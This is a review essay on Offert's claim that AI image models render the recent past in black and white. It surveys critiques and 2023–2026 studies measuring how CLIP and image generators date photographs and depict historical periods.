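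One of Meyer's examples is the photographer Boris Eldagsen, who won a photography prize in 2023 with a generated picture in what he called the visual language of the 1940s, and then withdrew it. Meyer argues that this language comes only partly from photographs of the 1940s. Fashion shoots, film stills, record covers and video games had all imitated the decade before any model trained on them. Offert's thesis that the models tie each period to the media that recorded it therefore needs correcting. The Kodachrome colors of the 1935 parade could come from a later war film as well as from Hugo Jäger's slides. Offert had set these earlier imitations aside to isolate what the model adds, but without them it is hard to know what a generated picture's period look refers to.

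Meyer also thinks that the style is becoming the aesthetic of a new fascism driven by online platforms and by longing for a past that never existed. This could be true alongside Offert's claim, which is about what the models can show, not who uses them and why. A far-right movement might even find it convenient that pictures of fascism look safely old while its own generated pictures look like a lost golden age. However, Meyer's evidence for the political link is thin. It is mainly an affinity between nostalgia and populism, and Donald Trump and Elon Musk's enthusiasm for the tools.

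### Historical time as space

Offert's final, more abstract argument draws on the media theorist Friedrich Kittler's principle, as summarized by Sybille Krämer, that storage turns a process in time into an arrangement in space. A vinyl record does this with music by giving each moment of the song a place in the groove. Offert argues that embedding models wrongly apply the principle to historical time. Encoded as space, historical time "has no gaps, and does not even allow for gaps", so there are "no dots left to connect". This would rule out history in Benjamin's sense, because he wanted to break open the continuum between then and now.

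In one sense, the claim is correct. Between any two vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ there are always others:

$$z(a)=(1-a)\,z_1+a\,z_2,\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

If $z_1$ represents a photograph of a 1935 rally and $z_2$ a recent phone snapshot, the formula with a = 0.5 gives the vector halfway between them. For the simplified vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), the midpoint is (1, 1). A decoder like DALL·E 2's can turn such a vector into a picture even if its training data contained no similar image.

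But the images a model has learned from don't fill this space. They are a finite set of points, crowded together for common subjects and sparse or absent for others. Similarly, a map grid gives coordinates to every spot in the Pacific, though most of those spots have no island. Offert's own results depend on such gaps, because if Tank Man is missing from DALL·E 2, there is a gap where the event should be.

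Mathematical continuity also doesn't rule out a historical break. A calendar has no gaps, but historians who use one can still treat 1933 as a rupture. A model could represent a rupture by placing pictures from 1932 and 1933 unusually far apart, which researchers could check by measuring the distances.

An important part of Offert's point still holds, and Meyer's work on archives helps to state it. According to the summary of an article by Meyer in DIZH's *Synthetic archives*, the stock of images behind generative AI is full of gaps and blind spots, and Western commercial pictures dominate it. An announcement by KISD, a design school in Cologne, adds Meyer's view that in a model's latent space, every possible image seems to fill a gap in the archive. The generator thus covers gaps in the record with plausible pictures without marking where the record ends, so a user may not notice that something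 is missing, whereas a historian who finds an empty folder would. Meyer's example is Kevin B. Lee's documentary *Afterlives* (2025), about images of crimes by the Islamic State. The images have become almost impossible to find online but have left distorted traces in training data.

### From old media to neural exchange value

Offert developed his argument further, with a different emphasis, in *There Is a Digital Art History* (August 2023), written with Leonardo Impett. The article cites the essay as work on inductive bias, meaning tendencies that come from a model's design and not from its data. The essay's experiments can't separate the effects of design from those of data, but the joint article treats this as an advantage and asks scholars to study the model along with their pictures. Impett and Offert worry that everyday use of such models solidifies the Western canon, but they also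 consider the models far richer in visual culture than earlier networks, and they tell art historians that the models "are our responsibility now". Their program is more hopeful than the essay's conclusion, which leaves the models no political use.

The University of Minnesota Press published Impett and Offert's book *Vector Media* in April 2026. In a Venice talk based on the book and also titled *Vector Media*, Impett and Offert (2025) describe a "media collapse", in which text, images and sound all become embeddings in one model. They call the value that a cultural object gains by entering the model's vector space its "neural exchange value". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Market in the Model*, explains the term with a photograph of a pet dog. On an online forum, the photograph communicates something to other people, but in the vector space it counts only through its position relative to other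 images. Salvaggio writes that Impett and Offert trace the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who drew on Marx's account of how a market makes unlike goods comparable.

The comparison with a market partly fits, since any two embeddings have a measurable similarity, whatever they were made from. But a price puts all goods on a single scale, whereas a vector has hundreds of numbers, and two pictures can be close for one query and far apart for another. Salvaggio acknowledges this difference, writing that CLIP sets a position instead of a price.

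The book's theory also moves away from remediation. In a March 2026 talk announced in Emory University's *Vector Media* (2026), Offert argued that earlier technologies built new media on existing ones, while machine learning systems dissolve existing media into a single space of comparison. This seems to contradict the essay's claim that old media are so persistent that the past can't be separated from them. The two claims are compatible if old media lose their material but keep their look. For example, the chemistry of Kodachrome film is absent from an embedding space, but its colors can remain strongly associated with the 1930s.

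Even so, comparable things aren't always easy to exchange. Offert could not replace the Kodachrome look of his parade image with that of a phone snapshot as easily as DALL·E 2's developers turned an image of a Victorian house into one of a modern house.

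## Measurements of how models date and depict the past, 2023–2026

Offert's thesis can be tested quantitatively. If CLIP associates historical periods with old media, changing a photograph's medium should change the date CLIP assigns to it, and a generator that depends on CLIP should produce old-looking pictures when the prompt specifies a period but no medium. Several studies since 2023 have tested these predictions, and others bear on his claims about lost events and about historical time as space.

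### Gray photographs and early dates

In *Blind Dates*, Barancová, Wevers and van Noord (2023) tested how well OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, can date photographs. They used 39,866 press photographs from 1950 to 1999, nearly all grayscale and mostly of everyday scenes, and set aside a fifth for testing. In a zero-shot test, the model compared each test photograph with a prompt for every year, such as "a photograph from the year 1962", and chose the closest match.

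Zero-shot matching was wrong by an average of 15.8 years (the mean absolute error). If the photographs are spread evenly across the fifty years, that is only slightly better than picking years at random, which would give an error of about 16.7 years, and worse than answering "1975" every time, which would give 12.5.

However, OpenCLIP tended to date the photographs too early, and the researchers suspected the lack of color. When they colorized the photographs with software and repeated the test, the error fell to 13.2 years and the predictions leaned slightly late. OpenCLIP dated one 1999 photograph to 1952 when it was gray and to 1999 when it was in color. Because only the color had changed, this is good evidence for Offert's claim that CLIP associates the past with black and white. His museum search lacked this kind of controlled comparison.

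Grayness doesn't explain every mistake. Another gray photograph was from 1952, but OpenCLIP dated it to 1999, then to 1954 once it was colorized. The colors in a colorized photograph also come from the software, so it isn't equivalent to one taken on color film.

Barancová and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on OpenCLIP's image vectors, with no text prompts. Its error was 6.65 years on the gray photographs and 6.79 on the colorized ones, and the early skew disappeared. The vectors therefore contain much more information about dates than zero-shot matching can use. Photographs with people were easier to date, possibly because of clothes and hairstyles, so this information isn't only about the medium. But the result doesn't show that grayness had stopped mattering, because a classifier trained only on gray photographs can't use grayness to tell 1955 from 1995. A mix of gray and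 color photographs would be a harder test.

*Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap between pictures and words more closely in three black-and-white photo collections, ranging from German colonial photographs to postwar Dutch press pictures. For each catalog term, the study measured how tightly its photographs cluster in CLIP's embedding space and how close the term's text vector lies to that cluster. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Photographs of mineheads, for example, cluster tightly, but the text vector for "mineheads" lies far from them. In two of the three collections, searches for such terms did worse than searches for terms that failed on both measures. Further training more than doubled the average search score, mainly by bringing words and pictures closer together.

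Sebastian and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP retrieved photographs poorly for "battle of the bulge" but well for "aircraft". A failed search for a named event may mean only that CLIP doesn't connect the name with the pictures, even though it groups the pictures together. The same could be true of Offert's historical prompts, such as Tank Man.

### The default look of the 1930s

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) set out to measure the period look that Offert had described from a few examples. They used three open image generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", with 100 activities, such as cooking dinner or listening to music, and ten periods. Each model generated ten images per prompt, giving a dataset of 30,000 images called HistVis. The prompts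 never mention a photograph or any other medium, which avoids the ambiguity of Offert's parade prompt.

Their Visual Style Dominance score is the share of pictures in the most common style:

$$\mathrm{VSD}(m,t)=\max_{s}P_m(s\mid t)$$

Here $P_m(s\mid t)$ is the share of model m's pictures for period t that have style s. Suppose a model makes 1,000 pictures of the 1930s, of which 770 are monochrome photographs, 150 are paintings and 80 are drawings. The score is 0.77, and the dominant style is monochrome. These are some of the results, as percentages:

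| Period in the prompt | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting, 88 | painting, 86 | engraving, 93 |
| 1930s | monochrome, 77 | monochrome, 79 | monochrome, 73 |
| 1950s | monochrome, 50 (no clear lead) | monochrome, 54 | monochrome, 66 |
| 1970s | color photograph, 91 | color photograph, 85 | color photograph, 33 (no clear lead) |
| 21st century | color photograph, 84 | color photograph, 94 | illustration, 83 |

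The default that Offert noticed is strong in all three generators. It follows the history of media fairly closely, changing to color between the 1950s and the 1970s. But his slogan about a black-and-white recent past is too broad. For prompts that used "20th century" instead of a decade, FLUX.1 and SD3 mostly made color photographs. The study can't test the marble half of the slogan, because its earliest period is the 17th century and it has no category for sculpture.

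De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also tried to remove the period look by asking SDXL for "a photorealistic image" with "black and white image" as a negative prompt. For the 1930s, painting, not color photography, replaced monochrome as the dominant style, at 51%. For the 17th century, engraving still accounted for 83%. This seems to confirm Offert's report that it is hard to make a generator depict an old subject in a new medium. However, the same request for the 21st century gave 90% illustrations, though color photographs of the present are plentiful. SDXL seems to have had trouble with photorealism in general, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with SD3 or FLUX.1, which produce photographic images more readily.

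The figures also depend on an automatic style classifier. It uses an image model called DINOv2, which at least avoids using CLIP to classify pictures that CLIP helped generate. The researchers trained the classifier on images from WikiArt, an online art collection, and it labeled about 89% of a held-out WikiArt sample correctly. They give no such figure for generated pictures, which may look different. When they allowed for classification errors, they estimated that 70% of SDXL's 1930s pictures were monochrome, with a range of 67% to 73%, so the main result holds. The classifier's broad categories are a more serious limit. It counts a photograph as monochrome if its colorfulness falls below a threshold, and would probably count Offert's Kodachrome-like parade as an ordinary color photograph. The monochrome share may therefore understate how often the generators imitate old media.

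### Modern objects in old pictures

The same pictures contain many anachronisms, including headphones in scenes of the 18th century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. To count them, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had GPT-4o list objects that might wrongly appear for each prompt. Three models then checked each picture for those objects and voted. They flagged about 25% of SD3's pictures of the 1930s, but less than 7% of SDXL's pictures of any decade.

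These rates are rough. The method agreed with human judges on 75% of a sample of SD3 pictures, but if people saw anachronisms in only a fifth of them, a program that always answered "no" would agree 80% of the time. Some prompts, such as "A person navigating using a device in the 17th century", also make mistakes more likely.

If 79% of SD3's 1930s pictures are monochrome and 25% contain an anachronism, then at least 4% must be both, and about 20% would be if the two were independent. In these pictures, the medium matches the period but some of the objects are modern. This fits Offert's distinction between new content and new media. It fits less well with his conclusion that nobody can use these models to make the past present, though he probably didn't have misplaced modern objects in mind.

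Models that read images can detect a modern object in an old photograph without judging it out of place. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AnachroBench*, inserted modern objects into 1,600 real photographs from 1870 to 1929 while preserving each photograph's style. They asked models whether the object was there and whether the scene was consistent with its country and period. They then calculated how often each model judged the scene inconsistent when it had detected the object. The rate was 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74% for GPT-4o, but only 23% for Llama 3.2, an open model that was among the best at detecting the objects.

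When Park and colleagues told GPT-4o when each object, such as the drone or the golf cart, had come into use, its score on 84 hard pairs rose from 10.7% to 92.9%. This suggests that its errors came more from failing to connect objects with dates than from the old photographic style. Repeating the test in modern-looking color would help to settle the question.

### Years in the embedding space

In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) address Offert's question of whether a model has an internal order of historical time or only surface statistics. They tested 37 models, CLIP and its relatives, on TIME10k, a set of 10,091 pictures of dated objects. They compared each picture's vector with those of prompts for every year from 1700 to 2024. The best model, a version of EVA-CLIP, had an average error of 6.20 years, and the best of OpenAI's CLIP models had an average error of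 6.76 years.

These results look much better than the 15.8 years in *Blind Dates*, but the task is different. Tekaya and colleagues have models estimate when an object first appeared, such as the year a car model came out, rather than when it was photographed. Cars and mobile phones make up about 87% of the pictures, and one of the best models dated both to within about 2.7 years on average. It was off by 18 years for ships and 33 for musical instruments. Prompt wording also had a large effect. One CLIP model's error was 8.79 years with "Was built in the year" plus the date, and 48.28 years with the date alone.

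The models' dating of cars may be evidence against a strict tie between period and medium. The pictures in TIME10k come from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, where recent color photographs of old cars are common. If the dataset contains many of them, the models must often be dating the car rather than the film. Tekaya and colleagues didn't separate old photographs from new ones, so this is a guess, but their data could be used to check it.

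The team also compressed CLIP's vectors for the 325 year prompts to a single dimension and compared the resulting order with the calendar. The rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 would be perfect chronological order and 0 no relation. Loose associations between dates and styles wouldn't require this much structure. The result doesn't yet establish that CLIP has a world model, because the order could come partly from the numbers as text. A comparison with prompts about prices or page numbers would show how much of the order is specific to history.

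Tekaya and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve through the year vectors and used it as a timeline. They sorted the points by year before fitting the curve, and such a curve is continuous wherever the points lie, so it doesn't prove Offert's claim that historical time, once encoded as space, has no gaps. They don't report the distances between neighboring years, which could reveal a rupture such as 1933.

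Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, build directly on Offert's essay. They write that any such dating presupposes a translation of time into space, since it treats distance between images as distance in history. Part of the spatial character that Offert attributes to the models may therefore come from how people use them.

Their own test covers 6,000 artworks from 1401 to 2000. A predictor trained on CLIP's image vectors had an average error of 65.7 years, compared with 143.6 for a baseline that ignored the picture. With DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, the error was 86.2 years, so training with text seems to help. With SigLIP2, another CLIP-like model, the predictor dated 15th-century works 87 years too late on average and 20th-century works 69 years too early. A predictor that minimizes its error will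 tend toward the middle of the range when a work's date is uncertain, so these errors don't necessarily show a preference for the past.

One example does resemble Offert's thesis, though it involves style rather than medium. The predictor badly misdated a 1961 drawing of a pulpit, apparently because its religious subject and ornament belong to an earlier period. Schneider and Bell chose such examples by hand, so we can't tell how common they are. They also warn that museum collections reflect what institutions chose to keep and digitize, so a model may learn the history of collecting along with the history of art.

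### Generators and dated subjects

Dates in a prompt can also affect what a picture should show. *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) contains 7,940 prompts about landscapes, animals, buildings, artworks and maps, and two people judged 500 of the resulting pictures. Some prompts name a known subject at a particular date, such as the Berlin Wall in 1983 or a map of Europe in 1938, and these are closer to Offert's specifically historical prompts than anything in HistVis.

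None of the five generators applied the date or other time cue correctly in more than 75% of pictures in any category, and accuracy on historical maps was as low as 15%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the five, had the highest average, 46%, although FLUX.1 made far cleaner pictures. The 500 pictures were split evenly across five models and five categories, so each model's score in a category comes from only about 20 pictures, and small differences mean little. But accuracy was clearly low overall, which supports Offert's observation that generators lose historical particulars.

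*TempViz* doesn't test Offert's claim about media, because its prompts ask for photorealistic images and leave out people. Many of the prompts aren't about history, such as those for a one-month-old alpaca. Holtermann and colleagues also found that a CLIP-based score did not correlate significantly with human judgments about time, a further sign that CLIP is poor at matching written dates to what a picture shows.

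### Generators after CLIP

All three HistVis generators still use CLIP's text encoder. SDXL relies on CLIP, while SD3 and FLUX.1 combine it with T5, a language model trained only on text, according to *oboro* (2025). *NanoFLUX* (2026) reports that in FLUX.1 Schnell, T5 has 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and CLIP has 120 million. Yet SD3 and FLUX.1 rendered the 1930s in monochrome slightly more often than SDXL did. If CLIP's text encoder were the main cause of the period look, one might expect adding T5 to weaken it. The generators' training pictures are a plausible alternative cause, but comparing three models that all contain CLIP can't settle the question.

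Newer generators would make a better comparison. Qwen-Image processes prompts with a large language model, according to *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026), and *ImageTTS* (2026) describes the same approach in FLUX.2-klein. In *i1* (2026), a comparison of text encoders, a newer relative of T5 beat the CLIP-style models, but the best combination still included a CLIP-style model. According to *Banana100* (2026), Google's Nano Banana Pro produces a reasoning trace along with the picture and sometimes checks the result against the prompt. These steps could correct or reinforce an unwanted period look.

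Recent tests of generators touch on history but don't measure this look. One prompt in *ToolArtist* (2026) describes a woman walking through Whitechapel in 1889, and the scoring covers cobblestones, gas lamps and coal smoke, but not whether the picture imitates an old photograph. A test in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) checks for 1970s film grain only because the prompt asked for it. *Sci-VBench* (2026) compares 16 video models, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0, on scientific subjects. No comparable test of the leading image or video models on history has turned up.

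The HistVis prompts are public, so researchers could run them on a generator that doesn't use CLIP and see whether its images of the 1930s are still gray. They would need other prompts to test the rest of Offert's argument, because none of these studies used prompts for a fascist parade, in 1935 or today, or for a scene from antiquity.
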